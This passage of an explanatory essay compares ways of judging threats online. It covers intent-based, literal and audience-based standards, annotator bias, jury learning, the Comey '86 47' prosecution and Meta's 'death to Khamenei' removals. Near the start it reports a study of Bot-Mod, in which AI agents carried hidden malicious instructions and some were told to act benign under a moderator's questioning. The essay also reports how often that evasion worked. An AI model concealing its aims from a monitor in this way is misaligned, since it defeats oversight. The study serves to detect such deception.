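where d is how much better one intent explains the answer than the other, averaged over the answer's words and parts of words. Suppose the post alone suggests a 40% chance of subtle promotion and a 60% chance of organic contribution. If promotion explains the answer better by 0.07, the odds of promotion rise from 0.67 to about 1.96, a probability of 66%. Bot-Mod stops when it is 98% sure that the agent is malicious or benign, or after three questions. It flags the agent if the malicious intents together reach 50%.

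To test Bot-Mod, Al-Lawati and colleagues gave agents hidden instructions and had them write posts and comments, some in the kinds of community used to calibrate the system and others in new ones. For comparison, a language model read the same questions and answers and gave a verdict directly. The team also repeated the test after telling the malicious agents to act benign if a moderator questioned them.

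| Method | Communities | Malicious agents caught | Benign agents flagged | Caught when told to act benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot-Mod | Familiar | 67.2% | 9.1% | 70.6% |
| Bot-Mod | New | 58.2% | 7.0% | 62.6% |
| Model's verdict | Familiar | 63.9% | 14.0% | 52.6% |
| Model's verdict | New | 69.9% | 15.4% | 57.0% |

Telling agents to act benign fooled the model that gave a verdict but not Bot-Mod, apparently because sudden protests of innocence don't resemble an ordinary participant's answers. Questions helped most with comments, which are shorter than posts and reveal less. Still, nearly half of the agents in the test were malicious. If only one in 100 were, Bot-Mod, at its rates in familiar communities, would correctly flag about 67 of 10,000 agents and mistakenly flag about 900.

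The results are good evidence that a few well-chosen questions can reveal what an AI agent's post conceals, but they carry over to people only weakly. The researchers knew each agent's aim because they had written it, and nobody has such a record for a person. The agents also answered every question, while people may ignore a moderator, take offence or call a lawyer. Bot-Mod's calculation relies on different language models writing in similar ways, but an anxious teenager or someone writing in a second language could give an unusual answer for reasons unrelated to intent. The test also left out agents that cause harm by accident, so it can't help with people who frighten others without meaning to. Many people who make threats don't hide their hostility, and a moderator needs to know whether they are serious.

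### Guesswork, profiling and false claims

Nobody can observe intent directly, so most datasets record an annotator's guess. *Uddessho* (2024) reports strong agreement (0.84 out of 1) among six students who labelled the intent behind Bangla social media posts, but annotators can agree and still be wrong about what the speaker intended.

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked the emotions they had expressed in each. Other people and five language models then tried to identify those emotions. Averaged across the emotions, annotators of the writer's own age group, gender and race identified 29% of those the writers had reported, and less similar annotators identified 24%. The models identified 50%, but only 38% of their labels were correct. Choosing among 28 labels is harder than deciding whether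 a threat is serious, so these figures don't give an error rate for threats. But people who make threats have an obvious reason to hide what they felt, which these writers did not.

A model trained on such labels learns to predict how annotators who don't know the speaker will interpret a message. It is therefore closer to judging audience interpretation than its makers may realise, with the annotators as the audience. *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (2026) makes a similar point about misleading charts and data stories. It recommends against making intent the main criterion because judgments of intent depend partly on what the audience already believes, so evaluators with different outlooks may disagree.

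Systems that lack direct evidence of intent may infer it from who the speaker is. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, gave five language models the same jokes and changed only the identities of speaker and listener. When an able-bodied person told a joke to a physically disabled person, the models judged the intent malicious 46.2% of the time, compared with 21.4% when the roles were reversed. None of these jokes mentioned anyone's identity. The models could answer "uncertain" but hardly ever did.

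Kim and colleagues object that the models treated a speaker's identity as a substitute for evidence. They don't argue that a system should ignore identity, since the same remark can mean different things from different people. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Human institutions can show a similar pattern. After correcting its figures, the Metropolitan Police told the Oversight Board that it had asked platforms and streaming services to review or remove music 992 times in a year. Every request concerned drill, a genre especially popular with young Black people. This doesn't prove that the requests were unjustified, but a detector trained on the resulting 879 removals could easily learn to recognise drill instead of threats.

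A stated purpose may also be false. Anthony Elonis sometimes called his violent lyrics fictitious, and his wife was frightened anyway. If a platform spares anyone who writes "just joking", people who want to frighten others will learn to write it. Ignoring all such disclaimers would be unfair to the many people who are joking. A sensible system would count a disclaimer as evidence and give it less weight when the sender's other messages contradict it.

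### How courts infer intent

Defenders of intent rules reply that courts cannot read minds either, yet they routinely infer intent from evidence. A signature is evidence that someone meant to enter a contract, and the activists' own magazine was evidence that they knew the "GUILTY" poster would frighten doctors.

This is a good answer to the claim that intent is unknowable, but a weaker defence of classifiers, because courts have much more evidence than classifiers do.

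| A criminal court has | A classifier usually has |
|---|---|
| Testimony from the people involved | The message, and perhaps the thread and account history |
| Cross-examination, which can expose a false excuse | No chance to challenge an excuse |
| Weeks or months to gather evidence | A fraction of a second |
| A burden of proof, so that serious doubt favours the defendant | A threshold that someone at the company chose |

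A platform can narrow some of these gaps by setting a high threshold, sending uncertain cases to a person and letting the speaker explain. It also needs less proof to delete a post than a court needs to imprison someone. But more time and expertise are not always enough. In the drill case, Meta had specialists and information from the police and still lacked sufficient evidence. Meta didn't normally allow appeals against such decisions, and the account's owner got one only through an error. An ordinary reviewer then restored the clip, but Meta removed it again after a second police request.

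Courts make mistakes about intent too, particularly with art. Prosecutors have used violent lyrics as evidence of guilt. In *The Threatening Nature of “Rap” Music*, Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich found that participants rated identical violent lyrics as more literal and more offensive when they believed the lyrics came from a rap song rather than a country song, whatever race they believed the songwriter to be. A defence lawyer can at least tell a jury about this research, but there is no comparable step before a classifier scores a song.

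### Intent to frighten and intent to attack

"Did he mean it?" can mean either "Did he want his words to frighten someone?" or "Did he plan to do what he described?" The answers can differ, as they do for these four people who write about killing a flatmate.

| | Has no plan to attack | Plans to attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants to frighten the flatmate** | A bully who is bluffing | An attacker who warns his victim |
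| **Does not want to frighten the flatmate** | Someone joking about the dishes | An attacker who writes only in a private diary |

American threat law is concerned with fear, so someone who threatens an attack can be guilty even if he doesn't plan to carry it out. Rules for software often confuse the intent to harm with the intent to frighten. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) prompts a language model to look for language that "expresses an intent to harm, intimidate, or cause fear". But a bluff works only if the sender expresses an intent to harm and hides that he only wants to intimidate. Meta handles the distinction better in part of its policy. It removes threats of serious injury against private individuals whether or not they are credible, which protects people from fear as well as violence. For public figures, it removes such threats only if they are credible.

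The two intentions also call for different evidence. Repeated messages to someone who has asked the sender to stop suggest a wish to frighten, or at least indifference to the fear. Buying a weapon or watching the flatmate's movements suggests a plan. If a company trained a classifier to recognise attempts to frighten people and then used it to decide whom to report to the police, the classifier would flag the bully and could easily miss the man with the diary.

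## The case for judging audience reading

A mother who receives "I know which school your daughter goes to" from an unknown number may keep the child at home for a week. The sender could be a bully who is bluffing, a man who plans an attack, or another parent whose number she forgot to save. She can't tell which, and she is just as frightened in each case. People who favour judging audience reading conclude that a system meant to protect her should judge the message by how she is likely to understand it.

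Justice Barrett used this argument in her *Counterman* dissent. Threats can also drive people out of public life. *Considering the Context of Online Threats* (Lidsky and Norbut, 2018) describes Gamergate, a 2014 harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. Several women fled their homes, and a journalist and a game designer said they would leave the industry. Even when an attack is unlikely, some targets permanently change how they live. A rule that excuses every sender who meant no harm leaves those targets to bear the consequences.

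Judging audience reading also works better for two messages that a literal rule gets wrong. The text about the dishes can stay if the flatmate laughs at it, and the platform can act on the message about the school if it frightens the mother. The platform doesn't have to guess either sender's purpose, and it can often ask the recipient how they took the message.

### Toxicity as an event

Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, turn this view into a formula. They use "toxic" to cover hateful, abusive and offensive speech. They argue that toxicity arises when an audience, in a particular context, perceives a message as breaking a relevant norm and feels stress as a result, so no text is toxic by itself. Under their formula, a vicious insult in Chinese scores low if the recipient can't read Chinese, however hostile the sender was, while a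 flirtatious joke meant as a compliment can score high.

For one reader, the formula is

toxicity = g(v, s)

where v is how far the reader thinks the message breaks a norm and s is how much stress it causes, both from 0 to 1. Berezin and colleagues leave the function g open, but it must give zero if either v or s is zero, and it must never fall when one of them rises. A doctor's bad news scores zero because it causes stress without breaking a norm. Multiplying v by s is one of the options they suggest. Suppose the old friend gives the text about the dishes 0.1 for norm-breaking and 0 for stress, while the new flatmate who saw the plate fly gives it 0.9 and 0.8. The text then scores 0 for the friend and 0.72 for the flatmate.

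For a group, Berezin and colleagues suggest a weighted average. If both people see the text in a household chat and count equally, it scores 0.36. If the new flatmate gets 90% of the weight because the text was aimed at her, it scores 0.65. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the text only with the second set of weights. They don't prescribe the weights, but they want designers to state whose interpretation a system estimates.

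This position paper contains no measurements. The signs of stress it suggests range from cortisol and heart rate to changes of tone in replies. Blood tests are impractical for moderating a website, and people who reply angrily may have been angry already. A system that screens messages before delivery has no reaction to measure, so it has to predict one. Berezin and colleagues also warn that companies could use their framework to justify monitoring users' emotions. The framework is more useful for designing tests. A tester can keep the words fixed, change the recipient or their relationship to the sender, and see whether the system's verdict changes when it should.

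### Whose reading counts

Justin Carter, a young gamer, had at least two audiences, the person he was arguing with and a stranger in Canada who was alarmed by his words. In February 2013, two months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, Carter wrote on a public Facebook page, "I think I'ma SHOOT UP A KINDERGARTEN". He was arguing with another player of the online battle game League of Legends, who had apparently insulted him first. According to his father, Carter immediately added "LOL" and "J/K", for "just kidding".

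The other player did not alert the authorities, but the Canadian woman took a screenshot, looked up Carter's address and contacted the Texas police, who found no weapons in his home. A judge eventually set bail at $500,000, and Carter spent four months in jail before an anonymous donor paid it. Five years after the post, prosecutors dropped the felony charge in exchange for a guilty plea to a misdemeanour.

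A system that judges audience reading could use any of four readers, and each has drawbacks:

- **The target** has the most at stake but may know little about how the speaker usually talks. Carter named no particular kindergarten, so he had no specific target.
- **The intended readers** usually understand the speaker best. They may also share the speaker's hostility. Supporters of the activists who made the "GUILTY" poster had no reason to fear it.
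- **Strangers who find the post later** may be the only people who raise the alarm, but they often lack the context.
- **A reasonable person** is a fiction, so a judge or a designer has to decide what that person knows.

Lidsky and Norbut combine three of these. They would punish a statement only if the target and the immediate audience would reasonably have perceived it as a threat in context. Carter's immediate audience was the other player and anyone else who commented at the time. Lidsky and Norbut exclude strangers who read the statement later because they fear that police and prosecutors will otherwise single out young or unpopular speakers whose manner of speaking they dislike.

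Others reply that anyone who posts in public should accept the risk of being misunderstood. That argument has some force for a post about shooting children two months after Newtown, and the woman in Canada was right to worry. But her alarm justified a police visit better than it justified four months in jail. A stranger's reading may be reason enough to check a post and still be a poor basis for punishing its author. Berezin and colleagues similarly separate measuring harm from deciding what to do about it.

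### Hashtags, emoji and in-group language

Outsiders misread posts for predictable reasons, many of which Lidsky and Norbut describe. A teenager who comments "dead" under a baby photograph means that it is adorable, but her father may think she is suicidal. Some people mark sarcasm with a hashtag that others don't recognise. The crying-with-laughter emoji can look like grief to readers in the Middle East. When Lidsky and Norbut wrote, the gun emoji appeared as a space pistol on some platforms and a revolver on others, so a recipient could see a real weapon when the sender had chosen a toy.

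A platform's design also affects meaning. Twitter's limit of 280 characters left little room to signal a joke, and a tweet could look menacing when separated from the rest of its thread. Snapchat deletes messages soon after the recipient opens them. In 2017 police in Indianapolis arrested a student over a Snapchat message about his school, although school officials said its content remained unclear. They had to rely on the memory of the classmate who reported it.

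Lidsky and Norbut want courts to hear expert witnesses on such conventions, as they already do on drug slang. They also propose a pretrial hearing where a defendant can show that, in context, the words were not a threat. Carter might have used one to explain "J/K" and the habits of League of Legends players. A classifier gives speakers no such hearing, and how well it handles slang depends partly on the people who labelled its training data.

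### Whose reading the labels record

Developers usually pay several people to label each text and then combine their answers. If three of five annotators call a comment harmless and two call it a threat, a majority vote records it as harmless. That label doesn't show that two people disagreed, or who they were, so a model trained on it learns to label comments the way the largest group of hired annotators does.

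*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested how much the choice of annotators matters. In one study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts for offensiveness and racism and answered questions about their beliefs. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. The researchers measured racist beliefs using a standard questionnaire with items on topics such as whether racial inequality exists.

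In the first study, people with higher scores for racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist (correlation −0.57), as did more conservative people (−0.44). Race mattered less. Black participants rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants 3.59.

The findings on dialect are less straightforward. In 2019 two research teams, one led by Sap, reported that detectors wrongly flag posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. In the 2021 study, Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in their ratings of such posts, which casts doubt on the obvious explanation that white annotators misread the dialect. In the larger set of posts, conservative annotators rated those in African American English as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did. Hiring more Black annotators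 may therefore not be enough to remove the bias. Sap and colleagues suggest choosing annotators who speak the dialect or know that its typical words are not inherently toxic.

Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective API's scores with the ratings. For anti-Black posts, the API's scores correlated slightly more with the racism ratings of people who held more racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who held fewer (0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they call this part a pilot. The result suggests that a score presented as a general reader's opinion can be closer to some readers' opinions than to others'.

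Written definitions reduce disagreement among annotators but don't eliminate it. Literalists can blame the disagreement on the lack of a clear rule, and Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for personal impressions. But some of the datasets that showed bias against African American English came from annotators who had detailed definitions. Matter, Schirmer and colleagues (2024), in *Close to Human-Level Agreement*, report that two people used the same manual to label violent language in 3,028 posts from an incel forum. Their agreement was 0.65, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4's agreement was 0.62 with one of them and 0.54 with the other, so its measured accuracy depends on whose labels are treated as correct.

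### Choosing the jury

If annotators disagree because they are different people, a designer can keep their answers separate and choose openly which ones to use. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system to do this in *Jury Learning*. They started with 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five of 17,280 annotators. When they reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, annotators disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

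Their model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, much as a film service predicts what each customer will enjoy. It uses the text, the groups the annotator belongs to and that person's past ratings, so it can predict different ratings for two women or two conservatives. The designer then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The software draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating and reports the median result. It also reports how often juries of the same make-up would have decided differently.

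Suppose someone posts "Log on tonight and I'll end you" in a gaming forum. The model predicts that one in four regular players would call this a threat, compared with three in four people who don't play. The post comes down if more than half of a jury of twelve calls it a threat.

| Players on the jury | Non-players on the jury | Expected votes for "threat" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 3 | Stays up |
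| 8 | 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 | Stays up |
| 4 | 8 | 1 + 6 = 7 | Comes down |
| 0 | 12 | 9 | Comes down |

The sentence is the same in every row. Gordon and colleagues' software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. In a jury of eight players and four non-players, replacing three players with non-players raises the expected vote to 6.5 of 12, just over half. A moderator who learns that replacing three jurors would reverse the decision may want to read the post herself.

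To see whether designers would choose different juries, Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to assemble them. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people found in a standard dataset's implicit jury. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a conventional model that predicts the same rating for every juror.

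That is a real improvement, but the system still predicts how jurors would judge a new comment instead of asking the actual people. The designer can also choose jurors only by traits that the dataset records. This one recorded traits such as race, gender, age, education and politics but not whether someone plays League of Legends, which may matter more in a case like Carter's. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) criticises research on annotator disagreement for mostly considering one trait at a time, such as race. Gordon and colleagues' juries can combine traits, for instance by reserving a seat for a Black LGBTQ+ woman, if the dataset includes enough such people.

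### One model in three roles

*SPAR-Hate* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that looks for hate speech in English and Chinese by having a language model simulate readers, without using annotators' identities. The system first divides a text into parts, each about one target. The model then reads each part three times, as a Victim looking for harm and exclusion, a Moderator looking for broken rules, and a Cultural Bystander looking for slang and coded language. In each role, it must identify the words that support its answer. An auditing stage then compares the answers and settles conflicts.

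In a strict English test, the system had to identify the exact target, the exact words of the attack and whether the attack was harmful. A small open model, Qwen3-14B, scored 11.1 out of 100 when asked directly and 18.7 with the three roles. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the three roles with three runs of one neutral prompt, the model scored 11.6. Most of the gain in this test seems to come from the roles rather than the extra attempts. The gain on the equivalent Chinese test was much smaller, from 7.7 to 8.7.

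The test measures how well the system reproduces existing labels, so it can't show that the Victim role reads as real victims do. The auditing stage also requires at least two roles to support an answer, so a slight that only the Victim notices will probably be discarded. Majority voting among human annotators has the same problem. Jury learning lets a designer give more seats to the people most affected, whereas in this system a simulated victim is only one of three roles.

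Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, find that researchers increasingly treat disagreement among annotators as information instead of noise. They also find that most work on fairness in this field describes how models treat different annotators rather than how they should. Better software can show a company what each group would say, but the company still has to decide whose view to follow.

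### Hostile audiences and endless ones

Critics of audience reading worry that it gives the most easily frightened person a veto. Lidsky and Norbut, who take the harm of threats seriously, point out that if fear alone were enough, the state could ban crime reports and horror films. A hostile audience can also pretend to be afraid. If a platform removes whatever enough users call threatening, a group that dislikes a speaker can organise a hundred complaints to get their posts removed. Berezin and colleagues say systems should distinguish stress from mere disapproval and coordinated reporting, but they don't explain how.

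Under a rule that counts any reader's fear, a joke could also count as a threat merely because many people saw it, and online audiences have no natural limit. Suppose one reader in 10,000 would take a certain joke as a threat. If 600 people see it, roughly the number who followed Paul Chambers when he joked about blowing up an airport, the chance that it frightens at least one of them is about 6%. If 50,000 people see it, the chance is over 99%.

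Defenders answer both objections by asking how a reasonable reader who knows the context would understand the words. A federal appeals court used this standard in 2016, defining a true threat by how "a reasonable recipient familiar with the context" would interpret it. Neither organised complaints nor the one frightened person in 10,000 would change that reader's interpretation. The High Court set a similar limit in Chambers's case. In criminal cases, Lidsky and Norbut would also require proof that the speaker wanted the target to fear violence or knew that the target would, which is stricter than the recklessness standard the Supreme Court later chose.

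This is a good answer, but it leaves open how much the reasonable reader knows. Suppose the man who texted about the dishes says such things to everyone, has never hurt anybody, and threw the plate at a wasp. A reader who knew all this wouldn't be alarmed, but the new flatmate doesn't know it, so her fear is reasonable. A standard meant to protect recipients should therefore assume that the reasonable reader knows only what the real recipient could be expected to know. That would protect the flatmate, and it would still protect Carter, because another League of Legends player could be expected to recognise trash talk.

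## The "86 47" seashell post under each standard

On 15 May 2025 James Comey posted a photograph on Instagram of seashells on a North Carolina beach, arranged to form "86 47". He captioned it "Cool shell formation on my beach walk". Nearly 200,000 people followed his account, and he deleted the post within hours. Comey had directed the FBI until Donald Trump, now the 47th president, fired him in 2017. On 28 April 2026 a federal grand jury indicted Comey on two charges of threatening the president's life, which carry a maximum of ten years in prison, according to Carolina Journal's *Comey alleges government surveillance after ‘86 47’ social media post*.

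Comey has asked Judge Louise Flanagan to dismiss the charges, arguing that the post is not a true threat. In a separate motion, he calls the prosecution vindictive, which the Justice Department denies. On 25 September, Flanagan postponed the trial before ruling on the motions (Raw Story, *Judge punts James Comey trial to 2027*, 2026). The arraignment is now due in January and the trial in February 2027 (Weston, *Federal case against former FBI Director James Comey in New Bern delayed*, 2026). On 23 October, Roberts called the prosecution's case comical but thought it "may well go to trial" (*Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case*, 2026).

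### Literal content

A reader who knows nothing about slang or politics sees two numbers. Comey told the talk-show host Stephen Colbert that his wife first wondered why someone had put their address in the sand. She had worked in restaurants, where "86" means to take a dish off the menu, or to stop serving a customer or throw him out.

*James B. Comey Jr.’s Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (Comey, 2026) relies on Merriam-Webster, which traces "86" to 1930s soda counters and defines it as "to throw out", "to get rid of" or "to refuse service to". The dictionary's article on the word mentions "to kill" as a recent sense but explains that the dictionary leaves it out because it is too new and too rare. Prosecutors (United States, 2026) cite *Cassell's Dictionary of Slang*, which lists "to kill, to murder" and dates it from the 1970s. They also cite a 1991 *New York Times*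 article in which a servicewoman in the Gulf War talks about men "getting eighty-sixed". The newspaper explained the term to its readers as military jargon, which the defence takes as a sign that most of them would not have known it.

The two sides also disagree about how to combine the numbers. Prosecutors define each number separately and join the definitions to get "Kill President Trump". Comey (2026), in *James B. Comey Jr.’s Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss*, objects that a phrase can mean something its parts don't. For example, a "golden boy" is not made of gold. Americans have put "86" in front of the numbers of at least four presidencies, and the defence says the combination means opposition to the president or his removal by political means. Prosecutors answer that "get rid of" can itself be a euphemism for killing. It can, so the milder definition is ambiguous, but that doesn't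 make murder its ordinary meaning.

Under a literal rule, the post would therefore stay up. But reaching that result requires knowing how people use "86", because nobody can work out its meaning from the digits, and usage changes.

A text classifier might receive only the caption, which is harmless by any standard. If other software first extracted the numbers from the photograph, the classifier would also receive four digits that appear in prices and part numbers. Its threat score would depend on its training data. A model trained before Trump's return to office would have had few examples connecting 47 with him. News from 2026 may include many uses of "86 47" next to "threat" and "kill", mostly in articles about this prosecution, so a model trained on it might give the slogan a higher score even if the people who use it still mean the same thing.

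A company could instead put the phrase on a blocklist. That would remove advertisements for the "86 47" T-shirts sold on Amazon, photographs of the signs that protesters carried in April 2025, and news reports about Comey's case. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, has said the phrase "is used constantly". If the software ignored spaces and punctuation, it would also block posts that mention the house number 8647 or a restaurant bill for $86.47. Suppose 10,000 posts contained the phrase in a week and ten of their authors wanted to frighten somebody. The blocklist would also delete the other 9,990 posts, and those ten people could evade it next time by spelling out "eighty-six".

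A rule that treated both parties alike would also have to block "86 46", a slogan that appeared on anti-Biden merchandise and that the conservative commentator Jack Posobiec posted. If the rule blocked "86'd" as well, it would catch Matt Gaetz, the former Republican congressman, who used the term in 2024 to celebrate the departure of three of his own party's leaders.

### Speaker intent

At trial, prosecutors would have to meet *Counterman*'s recklessness standard. Comey's motion to dismiss does not address his state of mind, but the filings already contain much of the evidence about it.

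| Evidence | What prosecutors draw from it | What the defence draws from it |
|---|---|---|
| His wife texted him a definition of "86", "to get rid of or refuse service", at 3:12 pm, and he posted at 3:14 | The definition looks cropped, and "get rid of" can mean "kill" | He understood the phrase as a clever political message |
| He deleted the post the same day | Taking back a threat does not undo it | He acted once he learned that some people saw violence in it |
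| He then wrote that he "didn't realize some folks associate those numbers with violence" | He accepts that the phrase can have a violent meaning | He did not know of that meaning when he posted |
| His novel *FDR Drive* came out five days later | He understood how a public figure's hints can lead followers to kill, and he had a book to sell | The novel never uses "86" |

The text message appears to help Comey, since the definition his wife sent him contains nothing violent. It would help him less if the full entry listed killing and he had read it. The deletion is weak evidence for either side, because he could have taken the post down whether he was horrified at being misunderstood or had meant it as a threat and begun to worry about the consequences.

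In Comey's novel, a podcaster says of his enemies "They have to go", and his fans attack them. A prosecutor argues that the podcaster must have known what his listeners would do. The novel is good evidence that Comey had thought about deniable calls for violence, but it doesn't show that he saw "86 47" as such a call. The podcaster's offence is also closer to incitement than to a threat.

Prosecutors suggest that Comey wanted publicity. When his publishing agent told him that he had gone viral, he replied, "Not my intention, but I'll be OK if it sells books." Even if he did want publicity, a rude slogan about the president can attract it without anyone thinking of murder.

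Prosecutors also doubt that Comey found the shells by chance, since they lay behind a dune four miles along the beach from his house. They add that the post would be threatening no matter who arranged the shells. Under an intent standard, though, it matters whether Comey composed the message or only shared it.

The government's remaining theory is that Comey would have learned that "86" meant "kill" while prosecuting organised crime in New York in the early 1990s. A former mob boss told the FBI that "everyone knew" this. *James B. Comey Jr.’s Reply in Support of Motion to Suppress* (Comey, 2026) identifies a former mafia member, Salvatore Gravano, as a source for this meaning. Gravano also told officials that mafia members would have avoided the word around law enforcement and that he had never used it near Comey. According to the same filing, agents searched the FBI's investigation database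 and its mafia case files without finding a conclusive example. Agents who had spent years on mafia cases did not recall hearing the word used that way. Prosecutors say the searches are inconclusive and disprove nothing. The searches can't show that Comey never heard the word used that way, but the government will have the burden of proof at trial.

### The investigators' AI query

Agents also used AI tools to look for evidence that "86" was mafia slang. ABA Journal reports that, according to Comey's lawyers, the tool's answer described the idea as an "urban legend". The lawyers' brief attributes the same phrase to "FBI agents' research". Neither account gives the agents' question, the name of the tool or the rest of its answer. Those details matter because "Is it true that '86' comes from the mafia?" and "Which criminals have used '86' to mean 'kill'?" could produce different answers. An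 answer based on a web search would also deserve more weight than one based only on the tool's training, provided the sources were good.

The explanations that trace "86" to burial contradict each other, as folk etymologies often do, which is another reason to suspect a legend. The agent's search warrant applications explained the term as taking someone "eight miles out of town" and putting them "six feet under". A Wikipedia entry that prosecutors cite derives it from the dimensions of a grave, eight feet long and six feet deep.

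But people can use a word in a violent sense whatever its origin, so the AI tool's answer does not refute *Cassell's*, nor is it evidence of what Comey knew or how his followers read the post. Gravano, if he is telling the truth, heard mafia slang spoken, while a language model's answer is based on what others have written about it.

In court, Comey's lawyers use the AI answer mainly to question the agents' candour. They say the agents had it before applying to search his Google account and did not tell the magistrate. They want a Franks hearing, in which a judge decides whether investigators lied or left out important facts to secure a warrant, as NOTUS's *James Comey Accuses DOJ of Lying and ‘Vindictive’ Prosecution in Seashell Case* explains. Prosecutors reply that the agent knew "86" had at least one violent meaning. A magistrate told about the AI answer could have considered it, even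 if only to give it little weight.

### Audience reading

The United States says there is "no serious dispute" that an objective viewer "could read it to mean 'Kill President Trump'". Some people did read it that way. Two residents of the town where Comey was staying alerted the police chief, and a relative texted his wife that the phrase was "a call for violence no matter how you spin it". The FBI and the Secret Service investigated. A gunman had wounded Trump at a rally ten months before the post, and another man had waited for him with a rifle at a golf course eight months before it.

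The defence replies that ordinary readers would have recognised a political slogan, especially on an account whose earlier posts had backed Kamala Harris for president. It cites a June 2026 decision about a group that flew an "8647" flag at a Washington demonstration for Trump's impeachment. The judge ruled that no reasonable observer could have seen the flag as a threat to Trump's life, while accepting that "86" has no single meaning. Prosecutors say the demonstration made the flag's meaning clear in a way that the beach setting of Comey's post did not.

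Reactions to a post are also less independent than they look. One of the government's witnesses, whom Comey's lawyers describe as estranged from him and biased, first took "86" to mean that a restaurant had run out of something. She began to think the post could be a call for violence only after hearing Trump's former lawyer Rudy Giuliani discuss the mafia theory on a podcast, according to ABA Journal. When people see a post after hearing politicians explain it on the news, their reactions partly reflect those explanations.

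Comey's lawyers want the judge to rely on the indictment, dictionaries and public usage, which is close to a literal standard. Prosecutors want a jury to consider the full context, but some of the context they offer cannot have affected the audience. Instagram users had not seen the text from Comey's wife, and the novel was not yet on sale. Readers did know about the assassination attempts, though the defence dismisses these because none involved "86 47". People who have recently seen a president shot may take a hint more seriously.

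The word "could" in the prosecutors' claim describes a possible reading, one that some sensible person might reach. The legal test depends on the probable reading, which is how a reasonable recipient familiar with the context *would* interpret the words, and the indictment also uses "would". "Could" fits the recklessness standard, which concerns what the speaker knew others could make of his words. Before trial, the prosecutors' main argument is only that a jury should hear the evidence and decide. They point to a 2026 appeals court ruling that revived threat charges because the two sides disputed the role-playing context of an online game. Showing that a violent reading is possible may therefore help get the case to a jury, but it is not enough for a conviction.

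A reader can see violence in the post without seeing a threat. In a hypothetical group of 100 reasonable readers, 30 might think "86" here means "kill". If 25 of those think Comey is wishing for Trump's death or urging others to bring it about, and five think he is announcing that he will do it himself, only those five see a threat in the ordinary sense. Trump said that Comey was "calling for assassination of the president", which describes an appeal to others. The defence says such an appeal could only be incitement, which the indictment does not charge. It relies on a 2012 decision in which the appeals court covering North Carolina found no true threat in posts saying that an activist "must be killed". The prosecution answers that the 2012 court ruled on facts proved at trial, and that urging followers to kill someone can frighten the target as much as a direct threat does.

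A classifier that perfectly predicted those 100 readers' judgments would give the post a threat score of 0.05. It would flag the post at a threshold of 0.03 but not at 0.5. Flagging whatever anyone *could* read as a threat amounts to setting a very low threshold. That is more suitable for deciding whether the Secret Service should call someone, as it called Comey that evening, than for deciding whether to send someone to prison.

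## Moderation errors without context, and what context repairs

James Comey's lawyers have had months to explain four digits, while a person who reviews posts for a social media company has seconds and often sees little besides the post itself. With so little context, reviewers and classifiers remove slogans, quotations, jokes and in-group language that threaten nobody, and leave up veiled threats. Context would prevent some of these mistakes, but it is less clear whether a company can supply enough of it across millions of posts to do better than judging the words alone.

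### "Death to Khamenei"

In July 2022 someone posted a cartoon in a public Facebook group for supporters of freedom in Iran. It showed the country's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, whose beard formed a fist gripping a blindfolded woman in a hijab. The Farsi caption directed *marg bar* at the "anti-women Islamic government" and at Khamenei, its "filthy leader". *Marg bar* literally means "death to", but Iranian protesters also use it to mean "down with". The post appeared a few days before the government's National Day of Hijab and Chastity, which critics used as an occasion for protest.

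Another user reported the post as hate speech, and a Meta reviewer removed it as a threat. According to the Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023), the post's author got a strike that, combined with earlier strikes, led to a seven-day ban on posting and a 30-day ban on taking part in groups. Meta told the author only about the seven-day ban. The author appealed within hours, but Meta's software closed the appeal before anyone read it.

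The reviewer had followed instructions. Meta's unpublished guidance generally allowed "death to" statements, on the reasoning that death "is not itself a method of violence". It made an exception for any "high-risk person", a category that included heads of state, candidates for that office, activists, journalists and people who had survived assassination attempts. Reviewers therefore applied a formula:

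"death to" + high-risk person = remove

This rule considers only a post's literal wording and one fact about the target. Heads of state face a real risk of assassination, and Meta told the Board that it needs such "bright-line" rules and accepts that they sometimes lead it to remove posts containing no credible threat.

Only Meta's specialist staff could make exceptions, either for one post or for every use of a phrase. They had allowed "death to Khamenei" across the platform three times: during protests over fuel prices in 2019, during protests over water shortages in 2021, and around the 2021 election. They did not do so in 2022 because the company had become more hesitant after public criticism of an earlier exception for "death to" statements about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In September 2022 Jina Mahsa Amini died in the custody of Iran's morality police, and protests spread across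 the country. Meta then allowed the phrase "I will kill whoever kills my sister/brother", which literally announces a killing, while reviewers continued to remove "death to Khamenei", a common protest chant.

After the Board took up the case, Meta restored the cartoon as newsworthy but maintained that it broke the rules. By then the day of protest had passed and both bans had expired.

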